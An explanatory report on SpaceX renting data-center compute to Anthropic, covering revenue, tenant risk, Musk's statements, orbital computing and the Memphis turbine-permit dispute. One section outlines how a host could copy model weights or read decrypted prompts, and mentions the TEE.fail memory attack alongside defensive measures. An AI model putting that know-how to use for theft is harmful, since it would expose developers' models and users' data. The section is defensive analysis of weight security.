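SpaceX's first earnings report after its IPO showed higher revenue than analysts had forecast, but its shares, already below their $135 offer price, fell more than 8% in after-hours trading, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026).

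AI revenue that quarter was $1.74 billion higher than in the first quarter, and Customer B supplied $1.52 billion, or 87%, of the increase. Most of the rest of the segment's revenue came from X and Grok, which SpaceX already had. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* says the AI money came "almost entirely" from renting out GPUs, which is true of the growth but not of the total.

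SpaceX did not disclose the reduced fee for May and June in its prospectus, but the second-quarter figure also helps to estimate it. Two months at the full rate would have cost Anthropic $2.5 billion. If Customer B is Anthropic, it paid about 60% of that.

Anthropic (Customer B) paid SpaceX $5.03 billion in the third quarter, or about $1.68 billion a month, which made it a bigger customer than the US government. SpaceX's second-largest customer, which 杨 thinks may be several government agencies counted together, supplied 16.6% of revenue. Musk expects NASA, once one of SpaceX's most important customers, to account for less than 5% of revenue in 2026.

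*SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports an operating profit well above the $2.33 billion analysts expected. The AI segment made its first profit, after losing $2.47 billion in the first quarter. Starlink's segment still earned the most, with an operating profit of $2.37 billion, while all of SpaceX's other businesses together added only about $0.4 billion. AI had passed Starlink in sales but probably not in profit.

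The rent still matters to SpaceX's operating profit. If Anthropic had left in June and no other customer had replaced it, SpaceX would have lost about $5 billion of revenue and saved only a few hundred million dollars on electricity and repairs. Its $2.79 billion operating profit would have become a loss of around $2 billion.

### Does renting already bring in more than half?

SpaceX's third-quarter accounts don't support the claim, made in several November reports, that the company was earning more than half its money by renting compute to Anthropic and Google. Udinmwen makes this claim, as does *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026).

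SpaceX's AI segment, which includes advertising on X, made up 52% of revenue. *SpaceX“神秘大客户”揭晓？* (黄, 2026) gives a narrower figure of $7.02 billion, or 48% of revenue, for AI products and infrastructure. That figure still includes Grok subscriptions and the revenue of Cursor, the coding company SpaceX bought, so rent made up less than 48% of revenue. Anthropic alone made up 34.5%.

Renting out compute should soon bring in more than half of SpaceX's revenue. From December, Anthropic and Google are due to pay about $4 billion a month between them, or $12 billion a quarter. If SpaceX's other revenue stays at its third-quarter level, those payments would make up 56% to 61% of the total. Anthropic's share would rise to between 43% and 47%.

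Rent is also essential to Johnsen's goal of an annual revenue run-rate of $100 billion by the end of 2026. SpaceX has to earn at that pace for only one month. The December fees from Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI, annualized, come to about $50 billion, half of the goal.

### Spending more than it earns

SpaceX is using the good results to build much more. It spent $19.6 billion on capital projects in the third quarter, more than its total revenue and about eight times Starlink's operating profit. Starlink can keep SpaceX in business if rents collapse, but it can't pay for construction on this scale, so SpaceX needs lenders as much as other neoclouds do. Gerut cites analysts' forecasts that SpaceX's debt will reach $350 billion in 2029.

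SpaceX wants more than 2 gigawatts of computing capacity on the ground by the end of 2026, and 5 to 10 gigawatts in 2027. It may not reach even the first target. Epoch AI's late-2026 estimates for the two Colossus sites add up to 1.3 gigawatts, though SpaceX's target may also include cooling or other buildings.

The target for 2027 looks even less likely. Expanding from 2 gigawatts to 5 would cost $114 billion, and expanding to 10 would cost $304 billion, at the average Epoch AI uses of $38 billion per gigawatt. Analysts expect SpaceX to spend about $70 billion in total in 2026. SpaceX may build more cheaply than others, but most of the cost is chips, which it buys from Nvidia as other companies do.

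The risk has changed since May, when SpaceX rented out chips that it already owned and couldn't use well. It now orders new chips partly because it expects to rent them out, though the longest commitment from its main customer ends in the spring of 2027.

### Could SpaceX easily find another tenant?

SpaceX told the SEC in a June letter that if Anthropic left, the capacity it rented "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because AI compute was scarce. Cape Fear Advisors, which quotes the letter, also found that a single customer accounted for 27.7% of the money customers owed SpaceX at the end of the third quarter.

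The claim was reasonable in June, and Google's contract soon supported it. Sean Cray, who covers technology at the credit rating agency Moody's, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that other companies would probably want the capacity because everyone was racing to secure it.

To replace $3.1 billion a month in revenue, SpaceX would need more than three new customers renting as much as Google does. Only a few companies rent compute on that scale. Microsoft has at least talked to SpaceX. Musk has ruled out OpenAI for now in his forecasts. Meta is large enough, but Reuters reported in July that Meta was in talks to rent capacity to Anthropic for up to $10 billion over two years. If that deal or others like it go ahead, Anthropic will have another supplier and SpaceX will have another competitor.

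The bigger problem is timing, because the shortage SpaceX pointed to in its letter is also one of the main reasons Anthropic stays. Anthropic is most likely to give notice when chips are no longer scarce and it can get compute more cheaply elsewhere. SpaceX would then be looking for new tenants when they, too, could find cheaper compute elsewhere.

Sridhar Tayur, a professor of operations management at Carnegie Mellon University, made a similar point to Quiroz-Gutierrez. The 90-day clause lets SpaceX take chips back for Grok, but it also lets customers leave if prices fall. He asked whether renting was "a one-off thing" or would become a permanent part of the business.

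Anthropic could also leave for reasons unrelated to the market, such as a dispute with Musk or the opening of its own data centers. SpaceX's argument would be stronger in that case, because the chips would still be scarce and three months' notice would give SpaceX time to sign another customer.

Anthropic is giving up about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX is asking $5 an hour for them, roughly twice what Anthropic seems to have been paying. If SpaceX gets that price, it will support the claim that the company can replace a tenant. But this is a small test, since 50,000 chips are less than a tenth of what Anthropic will probably be renting in December. Rents had also begun to fall by late November.

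Even a fairly smooth change of tenants would be expensive. Suppose that Anthropic left all at once, the chips stood idle for three months, and new customers then paid 30% less:

- Three idle months would cost SpaceX $9.3 billion.
- Nine months at the lower rent would cost it another $8.4 billion.

SpaceX would lose almost $18 billion in the first year, nearly half the rent. At its third-quarter rate, its operating profit is $11.2 billion a year. Profits should be higher by then because the rent is going up, but the cost of the new chips will rise too.

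The letter's "easily" is right only if chips stay scarce through 2027, at least two or three very large buyers want them at the same time, and the older chips remain worth renting. SpaceX could also use the capacity for its own AI, as it told the SEC. That would certainly be easy, but it wouldn't replace the income.

### "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete"

On 23 November, The New York Times, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that Musk had told his staff SpaceX was falling behind in AI. According to Faisal's summary, Musk told employees that the most important measure was how much money each chip earned, not a model's benchmark scores. He said companies that couldn't cover the cost of their chips might go bankrupt or end up renting them out.

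This remark was unflattering to Musk's own company because SpaceX was by then renting out chips on a huge scale. He also reportedly renamed the AI engineers' group chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete" (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat*, 2026). He may have meant the name as a joke or to annoy the engineers into working harder. Even so, it differs sharply from his explanation in May that SpaceX could spare the data center because Grok had moved to a better site.

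Ehsan (2026), in *Elon Musk Reportedly Told Staff SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI*, argues that by Musk's own measure, SpaceX's smartest move may be to help its rivals win. Rough figures for revenue per chip bear this out:

- Google pays about $100,000 a year for each GPU.
- Anthropic paid about $46,000 under the June terms, for a mix of new and old chips.
- Grok earned less than $1 billion a year in the spring, by New Street Research's estimate. SpaceX had kept about half a gigawatt for itself, enough for some 240,000 Blackwells, so Grok brought in at most about $4,000 per chip.

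The gap is too wide for better estimates to close. But the measure is unfair to companies building a new model, because a chip used for training earns nothing until the model is finished, and then only if the model is good. OpenAI and Anthropic would also have done badly by this measure in their early years. A company that allocates its chips on this basis will rent out its best ones and fall further behind, which makes sense only if it no longer expects to catch up.

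SpaceX is still pursuing Grok. In its third-quarter results, it listed wider use of Grok by businesses and consumers among the reasons for its growth, along with the compute contracts and Cursor. Johnsen said in September that SpaceX insists on short exit terms because its own AI products need a lot of compute and it doesn't want long rentals to hold them back.

Grok has become a small part of the business. After subtracting Anthropic's payments from the $7.02 billion for AI products and infrastructure, only about $2 billion remains for Grok, Cursor, Google, Reflection AI and any other tenant. By November SpaceX had also sidelined Grok Imagine. Kitson (2026), in *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate*, calls it a paradox that Musk's AI companies earn so much by supporting the competitors they want to beat. Renting out chips for Claude or Gemini also leaves fewer for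 Grok, which makes it harder for Grok to win the customers who would justify keeping more chips for it.

### Data centers in orbit

Musk said in May that SpaceX would greatly expand its computing service over time, mainly with orbital data centers. Anthropic "expressed interest" in several gigawatts of orbital capacity that month, but neither company has announced an order since.

The attraction of computing in orbit is power, because a satellite in the right orbit is in sunlight almost all the time and needs no grid connection, gas turbines or large batteries. It also needs no land. The main difficulties are the cost of launching the equipment and getting rid of heat. There is no air or water in space to carry heat away, so a satellite has to radiate it from large panels. Repairs are also much harder than on the ground.

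Sunlight near Earth carries about 1,360 watts per square meter, and good solar panels might turn a quarter of that into electricity. To supply Colossus 1's 340 megawatts in orbit, SpaceX would need roughly one square kilometer of panels and about 0.4 square kilometers of room-temperature radiators. "Several gigawatts" would need roughly ten times as much of both, probably divided among a very large number of satellites.

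SpaceX's orbital computing is still at the planning stage. Johnsen said in September that the company would launch its first computing satellites in 2027 and increase the number around 2028, 李 reports. He thought computing in orbit could cost the same as on the ground as early as next year, if reusable rockets make launches much cheaper.

That depends on Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, which had not yet flown a paying mission when Johnsen spoke. He expected the first one later that month and hoped SpaceX would recover both stages by the end of the year. For costs to match in 2027, a rocket still in testing would have to become cheap and routine to fly within about a year, and the first satellites would have to work well enough for their actual cost to be known.

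Outside observers are more cautious about the orbital data centers. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes them as "likely years away". Kathleen Curlee, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said in August that nobody knew whether data centers would work in space or be worth putting there. She called it "just a risky bet" in Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026).

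Even on SpaceX's own schedule, computing in orbit will make little difference to the Anthropic contracts. Either company can end them in the first half of 2027, before SpaceX has put significant computing capacity into space, and they expire in 2029, only about a year after the planned expansion begins.

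## What has Musk said about Anthropic, and what power does the deal give him?

Between February and November 2026, Musk called Claude's behavior "misanthropic and evil", then called Anthropic the leader in AI, then went back to mocking the company. He also said that SpaceX could take its chips back if Claude harmed humanity, but neither company is known to have disclosed such a term to investors. His real power comes from the deal's ordinary notice clause, which SpaceX could use from early 2027 to withdraw a large part of Anthropic's compute at 90 days' notice. Doing so would cost SpaceX about a third of its revenue.

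### What Musk has said, in order

In September 2025, Musk said that "winning was never in the set of possible outcomes for Anthropic", according to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026).

Musk's best-known attack on Anthropic came on 12 February 2026, after the company announced that it had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. "Your AI hates Whites & Asians, especially Chinese, heterosexuals and men," he wrote. He went on, "This is misanthropic and evil. Fix it" (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Brands Anthropic AI Models 'Evil' Amid Race Posts*). "Misanthropic," which means hating people, plays on the company's name, which comes from the Greek word for human. Musk was describing the bias he saw in Claude, but some coverage, including Kanchwala's *Your AI Hates Whites, Asians, & Chinese* (2026), reported that he had called the company itself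 evil.

Musk met senior Anthropic staff in the week before the May deal to learn what they did to make Claude good for humanity. He wrote that he "was impressed" and that no one had set off his "evil detector". Ji also quotes Musk's condition: "So long as they engage in critical self-examination, Claude will probably be good." A few days of meetings can't reveal much about how an AI model will behave, and Musk had financial reasons to like what he heard. Axios pointed out that the deal would spare him a multibillion-dollar write-down on unused chips just before SpaceX's share sale.

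In July, someone on X suggested that Musk could "kill" Anthropic. Musk replied, "I was clearly wrong about Anthropic," and called the company "obviously currently the leader in AI". He praised Mythos and Fable, the models Anthropic had released in June, and said of the company, "I would never cut them off in a way that hurt them badly". He cited Tesla's decision to open its patents to others as an example of how he treats competitors, the Star-Telegram reports.

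Musk's admission is less surprising given that public test results supported it. SpaceX had released Grok 4.5 the day before the Washington Examiner published its article, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked the model behind three of Anthropic's. SpaceX was also a public company by then, and its investors had reason to want its biggest tenant to do well.

On 7 October, Musk said that Grok Bot, a SpaceX app that carries out tasks for its users, would start sending work to Claude Opus 5.5 and other outside models (Constantin, 2026, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*). He promised "the best back end model for any given task" but didn't say which tasks would go to Claude.

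By 11 November, Musk was being sarcastic about Anthropic again. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* (2026) reports that he made fun of the possibility that Anthropic could create the superintelligence it fears, an AI far more capable than people. Less than two weeks later, he said that Anthropic could seek another 10 gigawatts of compute.

Musk's posts about Anthropic don't reliably predict what SpaceX does. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX grew from May to October, and his mockery in November doesn't seem to have affected them. The posts still matter because Musk runs SpaceX and has changed his mind about Anthropic at least twice.

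### Is there a "humanity clause"?

In a 6 May post quoted by Willison, Musk wrote, "We reserve the right to reclaim the compute". He said this would apply if a customer's AI did things that harmed humanity. NDTV then reported that the contract "allegedly includes a 'Humanity Clause'", which would let Musk evict Anthropic "in a heartbeat".

There is no good evidence for such a clause. Both companies have since described the agreements to investors. The passages that Willison and Cape Fear Advisors quote from their filings mention only the ordinary right to leave on 90 days' notice after an initial period. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) notes that the $120.5 billion total "can be reduced or cancelled under certain conditions", but the notice clause is enough to explain that.

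The full contracts are still private, so they could contain something close to what Musk described. Cloud providers usually have acceptable-use rules that let them suspend a customer for illegal or abusive activity. In January 2021 Amazon used its rules to stop hosting the social network Parler with about a day's warning. SpaceX may have similar rules, and Musk may have been thinking of them when he wrote the post. But a right to end the deal over "harm to humanity" would be much vaguer than a ban on fraud or hacking, and both companies would have had good reason to warn investors about it.

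Such a clause would be most useful to SpaceX during the non-cancelable periods, which end in January and March 2027, because SpaceX can't give ordinary notice before then. After that, SpaceX won't need a reason to leave, so the clause would only let it leave sooner.

SpaceX also operates the building, so it could disconnect Anthropic within minutes whether or not the contract allowed it. The contract would then determine what SpaceX owed in damages. Having to pay damages is a strong deterrent, but a court judgment a year later wouldn't prevent the immediate interruption for Claude users.

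Willison mainly objects that Musk would presumably decide for himself what counts as harm, and calls this "a new form of supply chain risk for Anthropic". The objection holds even if there is no clause about harm, because Musk could give notice for the same reason. Musk would be a poor judge of harm because he sells a competing AI.

Anthropic has its own arrangements for judging whether its work is good for humanity. It is a public benefit corporation, according to the cover of its S-1, and must weigh its public mission against its stockholders' interests. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the board. Mowshowitz doubts that the trust will do much for AI safety and points out that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Still, the trustees aren't supposed to gain financially when Claude loses customers.

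Musk has described SpaceX's right to take the chips back in three ways. On 6 May he tied it to harm to humanity, and on 28 May to a severe shortage of compute. In July he promised not to use it in a way that hurt Anthropic badly. All three statements can be true if SpaceX gives Anthropic plenty of time to move. The July promise is the most reassuring, but Anthropic probably couldn't enforce it, and Musk didn't say what he meant by "badly".

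### What Anthropic would lose

If Anthropic is Customer B, it paid SpaceX $5.03 billion in the third quarter, about half of the $9.86 billion it spent on compute and infrastructure. Cape Fear Advisors takes the total from Anthropic's filing.

SpaceX's share of Anthropic's computing power must be smaller than its share of the spending, because Anthropic pays more for short-term compute than it does under its multi-year contracts. If short-term compute costs twice as much, SpaceX supplied about a third of the computing power that quarter. In December, when the fee reaches $3.1 billion a month, its share would be almost half if Anthropic added nothing from other suppliers. Anthropic is adding other capacity, so the share should be lower.

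If Anthropic lost a third of its computing power, it could keep serving all its customers by cutting research. Suppose it had 100 units of compute, split equally between research and customers as in Amodei's model. After losing 33 units, it could keep all 50 that serve customers, but research would drop from 50 units to 17. Anthropic would probably both slow research and tighten usage limits. Either would help its competitors, including Grok.

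PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (Rolfes, 2026) estimated in June that an emergency move away from SpaceX would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion, including spare capacity, changes to Anthropic's systems and slower service. That is two and a half to four months' rent at the full fee of $1.25 billion a month, which applied from July. If the cost rises in proportion to the rent, it would be $7 billion to $12 billion at the December rate.

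Anthropic could pay that. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion, enough to cover the full SpaceX fee for three and a half years. Finding enough working chips would be harder.

Anthropic has several other possible sources of computing capacity. It expects capacity from Amazon, Google and Broadcom, and AMD, and it made a deal with CoreWeave in the month before the SpaceX announcement, according to Ji. It also discussed renting capacity from Meta, which would cost an average of about $0.4 billion a month, or 13% of the full SpaceX fee.

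Anthropic ordered most of this capacity to keep up with growth, though. If it used the new chips to replace SpaceX's, it would keep its current customers but have little capacity left for new ones. Anthropic seems unlikely to be able to replace all of SpaceX's chips within 90 days, but doing so by the end of 2027 seems much more plausible.

Rolfes is fairly relaxed about the wider risk. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, he argues that Anthropic has more room for error than a smaller AI company because it buys from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others. But he distinguishes between capacity that Anthropic has under contract and capacity that already has power and permits. In his June note, he raised Anthropic's score for "compute independence" from 5 to 8 out of 10 because of the SpaceX deal, mainly because a contract made its costs more predictable. That is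 an odd reason, because predictable costs are useful to investors but don't make Anthropic less dependent on a competitor.

Tight credit could also increase Musk's leverage. In its amended filing, Anthropic warned that some suppliers depend on outside financing, and that without it, capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". Cape Fear Advisors says that if debt markets are as closed as Musk claims, Anthropic's replacement capacity is less certain and the SpaceX agreement is the most likely to remain. Musk benefits from that view of the market, but Anthropic also identified financing as a risk.

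### What SpaceX would lose

SpaceX would lose its largest customer and, in the earlier example, almost $18 billion in the first year. That is more than the estimated $7 billion to $12 billion cost to Anthropic of an emergency move, although that estimate leaves out most of the sales Anthropic might lose. SpaceX would also have to explain to its lenders and shareholders why it gave up the income while spending more on new data centers than it earned.

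Evicting Anthropic could also hurt SpaceX's standing with its other tenants. Google also competes with Grok and rents from SpaceX on similar terms, so if Musk evicted Anthropic over a political argument, Google would have to consider whether it could be next. An eviction because SpaceX needed the chips itself would do less damage, since Musk has openly said this might happen.

Both companies therefore have strong reasons to avoid a sudden split, and a fight over price is more likely. At the December rate, a 20% increase would cost Anthropic about $7.4 billion a year. That is about the low end of the estimated cost of moving, so Anthropic might pay it for a year rather than leave in a hurry. Anthropic could also ask for a 20% cut, which would cost SpaceX the same amount, much less than losing the tenant would.

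Whether Anthropic or SpaceX has more bargaining power will probably depend on the market for chips. In May, Anthropic could hardly have found another supplier of this size. By late November, rents had begun to fall and some servers were going unsold, which helps Anthropic. If compute becomes scarce again by the spring, SpaceX will have more customers to choose from, and Musk will have more reason to keep chips for Grok.

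The effect on Anthropic would also depend on what SpaceX did with the chips. If SpaceX rented them to Microsoft, for example, Microsoft would need fewer from other suppliers, and Anthropic might get some of the chips Microsoft no longer needed. If SpaceX used them for Grok, there would be fewer chips for everyone else to rent.

Gene Munster, an investor at Deepwater Asset Management, told Roytburg in May that the deal had an 80% chance of still existing in two years. His main worry was that Musk "can change his mind". Andrew Moore, the former Google executive, expected both sides to find the arrangement stressful and thought Anthropic would have contingency plans for three, six and twelve months ahead. Roytburg still saw a danger in one of the three leading AI companies depending on a competitor's chief executive.

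The danger is real, but Anthropic had no safe choice in May. It was already rationing Claude, and refusing the chips would have prolonged that shortage to avoid a possible one later. The case for the original deal was stronger than the case for the later expansions, because each expansion made a sudden exit more damaging. Anthropic accepted that risk in return for longer non-cancelable periods, which protect it for a few months at a time if Musk changes his mind.

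### Suppliers that are also competitors

Anthropic has the same kind of problem with its older suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Forlini reports that in its S-1, Anthropic calls these relationships "multifaceted and complex" and warns that the three companies may put their own compute needs first. It also warns that they may "gain insight" into its business and its need for compute, which "could inform their competitive strategies".

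Forlini reports these warnings about those three companies, but the reasoning applies equally to SpaceX, which is also a supplier with a competing AI. SpaceX is a riskier supplier in one respect, because the other three have made "significant" investments in Anthropic and would damage their own holdings if they harmed it. SpaceX is not among the investors Forlini names, and its main financial interest in Anthropic's success seems to be the rent.

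Anthropic's long-term plan for reducing its dependence on SpaceX is a program called Anthropic Direct. Partners will supply the land, power and buildings and manage the sites, and Anthropic will lease the computing equipment for its own use. The lease payments come to $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest. Anthropic began signing these agreements only around the end of September 2026, so they will do little to reduce its dependence on SpaceX in early 2027. Anthropic will still depend on outside operators, but an operator without its own chatbot has less reason to study what Anthropic is doing than SpaceX does.

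### What could SpaceX learn from its own machines?

SpaceX can almost certainly learn a lot about Anthropic's business without breaking into its systems. It has to measure how much electricity each part of the site uses, and it probably sees how much data enters and leaves. Inference rises and falls with users' working day, while a large training run draws power in a different pattern. Even if all the data is encrypted, SpaceX could therefore estimate when Claude is busiest, how quickly demand is growing and whether Anthropic has started training there.

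Claude's weights, the numbers it learned in training, would be far more valuable, because anyone with a copy and enough chips could run the model. Anthropic must load the weights into the chips' memory to answer users at Colossus, and someone with full control of the servers could in principle copy them from there. A model with 1 trillion weights of one byte each would take up 1 terabyte. Sending that out would take about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, or 22 hours at 100 megabits a second.

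Slowing outgoing traffic therefore gives security staff more time to notice a theft. In May 2025, Anthropic said it had begun to limit the flow of data out of the systems that hold its weights. But this protects mainly against theft over a network, and the owner of a building can also physically remove a disk.

Users' questions and Claude's answers are exposed in a similar way. Encryption protects them on their way to Memphis, but the model can't normally work on encrypted text, so the servers have to decrypt it first. Someone with full control of a server might be able to read the text while it is decrypted.

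A large tenant can reduce these risks with several standard measures:

- It encrypts stored data and keeps the keys itself, so a stolen disk is useless.
- It runs its own software on the servers and gives the owner's staff no accounts.
- It uses locked areas, cameras, access logs and outside audits to make physical tampering easier to detect.
- It uses confidential computing, a hardware feature that keeps a machine's operator from reading data while the machine works on it.

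Nvidia has offered confidential computing on its GPUs since the H100, although it also depends on the ordinary processors in the server. It works in four steps:

1. The machine starts in a protected mode and records exactly which software it is running.
2. It signs this record with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the hardware.
3. The tenant's own system, at another site, checks the signature and the software.
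4. If both are correct, that system sends the key that decrypts the model, and the weights become readable only inside the protected part of the machine.

This should stop an administrator who tries to read the memory with ordinary tools, but it is weaker against someone who can open the server. In 2025, academic researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, in which they attached inexpensive equipment to a server's memory and extracted secret keys of this kind. Chip makers generally don't promise to stop physical attacks, and SpaceX's staff have physical access to every machine at Colossus.

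Neither company seems to have explained publicly which of these protections Anthropic uses there. SpaceX told investors that Anthropic keeps the rights to its models and data. Those rights would help Anthropic in court if SpaceX copied something, but they wouldn't prevent the copying. Amazon and Google could in principle also copy the Claude models they host, and Anthropic has trusted them for years.

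There is no public evidence that SpaceX has tried to copy Claude or read its users' data. If it did, it could lose Anthropic and Google as tenants and face a lawsuit over trade secrets. SpaceX can also study Claude by paying to use it, as it planned to do for Grok Bot, although Anthropic's terms forbid customers to train competing models on Claude's answers. Anthropic, in turn, receives the tasks that SpaceX passes to Claude through Grok Bot.

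The ordinary operating data may matter most. When the two companies next negotiate, SpaceX will probably have a good idea of how heavily Anthropic uses the chips, and so how badly it needs to keep them. Anthropic can see how well the site runs, but not how many other customers are waiting for the space.

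## How is the site powered, and what is the pollution dispute?

Colossus 1 now gets power from the local grid and gas turbines that have an air permit. In its first year, xAI ran it largely on turbines that had no permit, using as many as 35. Civil rights and neighborhood groups challenged this before a county board, which closed the case in December 2025 without deciding whether xAI had broken the law. The lawsuit now in federal court concerns other turbines, which power Colossus 2 from Southaven, Mississippi. Anthropic also rents part of Colossus 2.

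### Gas turbines before the grid

xAI began putting turbines around the Memphis building in June 2024 instead of waiting for the local utility. The utility buys its electricity from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which the federal government owns. TVA's board approved 150 megawatts for the site only that November, according to *xAI Colossus Memphis*, an unofficial guide to the permits and court papers.

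A gas turbine works much like a jet engine. It compresses air, burns gas in it and uses the hot exhaust to spin a generator. Manufacturers sell trailer-mounted versions, which a customer can set up far faster than a utility can build a substation.

The count of 35 turbines comes from the Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit law firm that represents xAI's opponents. Its *xAI built an illegal power plant to power its data center* (2026) gives the figure as "as many as 35". The firm also released thermal images in April 2025 that showed more than 30 turbines running, according to Floodlight's *A different set of rules*. A thermal camera detects heat, so it can distinguish a running turbine from an idle one. The opponents put the turbines' total capacity at over 420 megawatts, more than enough to run the whole site. None of the turbines had pollution controls, according to Wittenberg's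 *Musk’s xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer* (2025).

### What the turbines could emit

The main pollutants at issue are nitrogen oxides (NOx), which form when a flame is hot enough to make the nitrogen and oxygen in air combine. In sunlight, NOx reacts with other chemicals to form ozone, the main ingredient of smog. Turbines also release fine particles, carbon monoxide and formaldehyde, a carcinogen.

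Opponents estimate that the 35 turbines could emit 1,000 to 2,100 tons of NOx a year. The 15 turbines that the county later permitted could emit 87 tons a year. The permitted turbines produce about 16 megawatts each and would emit roughly one-seventh to one-fourteenth as much NOx per megawatt of capacity as the 35 turbines.

Most of the difference comes from selective catalytic reduction, which the permit requires. The operator sprays ammonia into the exhaust and passes the mixture over a catalyst, which turns most of the NOx into nitrogen and water.

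All of these figures are a turbine's "potential to emit", a legal measure that normally assumes it runs at full power all year:

Potential emissions = emissions per hour at full power × 8,760 hours

A turbine that runs half the time emits roughly half as much. Regulators use the potential figure because they have to decide on a permit before anyone builds the plant, but it doesn't measure how much pollution xAI released.

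### Boxtown

The neighborhood most often named in the dispute is Boxtown, in southwest Memphis, which freed slaves founded in 1863. *xAI Colossus Memphis* cites census data showing that 99% of Boxtown's residents are Black. At least 32 industrial sites lie within five miles, including an oil refinery and a plant that sterilizes equipment with a toxic gas. A 2013 study put the cancer risk from toxic air in the area at four times the national average.

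That study came out 11 years before xAI arrived, so the turbines could not have affected its result. But the result explains why residents objected so strongly to another source of pollution and distrusted a process that gave them no say until most of the turbines were running.

### The "nonroad engine" exemption

xAI did not apply for a permit until the winter of 2024–25, about six months after it began running turbines. Local officials said an exemption let it operate them for up to 364 days without one, Fortune (2025) reported. The argument depends on a distinction in the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution:

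1. A company needs an air permit before it builds a large stationary source of pollution, such as a power plant.
2. A "nonroad engine", such as the one in a bulldozer, needs no permit for each place it works. Its manufacturer has to meet federal emission standards instead.
3. A portable engine that stays in one place for less than 12 months can count as a nonroad engine.
4. An engine can't count as nonroad if federal standards for stationary sources apply to it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has such standards for gas turbines, including turbines on vehicles.

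The Shelby County Health Department relied on the third point and xAI's opponents on the fourth. The federal standards cover any turbine that burns more than 10 million British thermal units of fuel an hour, and the smallest model at Colossus 1 burned about 60 million. The opponents also complained that the county had quoted the definition of a nonroad engine but left out the part about stationary standards.

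The opponents had the better argument on the text. Their reading also fits the law as a whole better, because EPA has never set nonroad standards for turbines. If a turbine on a trailer were a nonroad engine, it would be exempt from the rules for power plants without having to meet any others.

### The July 2025 permit and the appeal

On 17 June 2025 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, notified xAI that it intended to sue. The Clean Air Act requires this notice 60 days before a lawsuit. Patrick Anderson, a lawyer for the NAACP, said that the 364-day exemption did not apply to turbines and that the 364 days had passed anyway. xAI replied that it took its commitment to the community and the environment seriously.

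The county issued a permit on 2 July for 15 permanent turbines. The Tri-State Defender, a Memphis newspaper, reported that the health department considered the plans compliant with federal, state and local rules. Also on 2 July, the department stated in writing that temporary turbines of any size needed no permit.

NAACP (2025) announced an appeal two weeks later, together with Young, Gifted & Green, a local environmental group. Their main arguments were that the county had misread the definition of a nonroad engine, and that the site was already a major source of pollution when the county approved the permit, because unpermitted turbines were still running there. They said the county should therefore have treated the 15 new turbines as an expansion of a large plant, which requires stricter limits and a study of the effect on local air.

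xAI meanwhile removed the temporary turbines. The Memphis and Shelby County Air Pollution Control Board heard the appeal on 15 December 2025, in a hearing that lasted seven hours. According to Tri-State Defender, xAI's lawyer called the law on temporary turbines "clear as mud". The county's lawyer said EPA staff had told the department that such turbines needed no permit. The board voted 6–1 against the appeal.

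MLK50, a nonprofit news site in Memphis, reports that the board voted to dismiss the appeal. Tri-State Defender describes the vote as approval of the permit, which was its effect. The board accepted that the removal of the temporary turbines had left nothing to decide, so xAI kept its permit and avoided a ruling on the year it had spent without one.

### The federal rule of January 2026

The EPA finished a new rule on turbines on 9 January 2026, less than four weeks after the board's vote, and published it on 15 January. Supporters of the lawsuits often describe it as closing the nonroad loophole. The NAACP responded that the decision shows companies "are not — and have never been" allowed to operate turbines this way.

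The text mostly supports them. EPA (2026) says it has historically treated turbines as stationary sources, "even those that may be portable". It decided against exempting temporary turbines, partly because an exemption could leave them "subject to no emission standards at all".

EPA did make the rules easier for temporary turbines. EPA's *New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026), a fact sheet on the rule, sets out the conditions:

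- The turbine can stay in one place for up to 24 months. If it stays longer, the ordinary standards apply to its whole time there.
- The owner can't swap it for another temporary turbine to extend the period.
- Its exhaust can contain no more than 25 parts of NOx per million when it burns natural gas.
- The owner needs a manufacturer's certificate and one test every five years, instead of a test every year.

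A company that meets these emission standards may still need a permit. The EPA wrote that permitting authorities can consider the combined effect of many temporary turbines at one site when they set limits.

The rule is good evidence that xAI's opponents were right about the law in 2024 and 2025, but it leaves open a future exemption. The law firm Clark Hill points out that if EPA adopts nonroad standards for turbines, those that meet them would no longer need the permits that power plants do.

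### How Colossus 1 gets its power now

By the end of summer 2025, the permitted turbines and TVA were powering Colossus 1, according to the NAACP's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026). xAI and its opponents agree on this, so it is fairly reliable. The newest substation should since have doubled the grid supply to about 300 megawatts.

The Shelby County Health Department's *Public Notice*, from about April 2026, shows that CTC Property, which holds the permit for xAI, asked to convert its construction permit into an operating permit and to cut the number of turbines from 15 to 12. The 12 turbines would provide about 190 megawatts.

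The Greater Memphis Chamber, a business group, calls the turbines "secondary emergency backup", which may understate how much they run. Epoch AI estimates that the computers need 340 megawatts at full load, and cooling and losses bring the whole site to about 475. The grid supplies 300, and the turbines could supply almost exactly the rest. Colossus 1 may not reach full load often, and its utility may provide more power than it announced. But if Anthropic keeps the chips as busy as its shortage of computing power suggests, SpaceX probably runs turbines there on ordinary days, not just in emergencies.

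### The Southaven turbines

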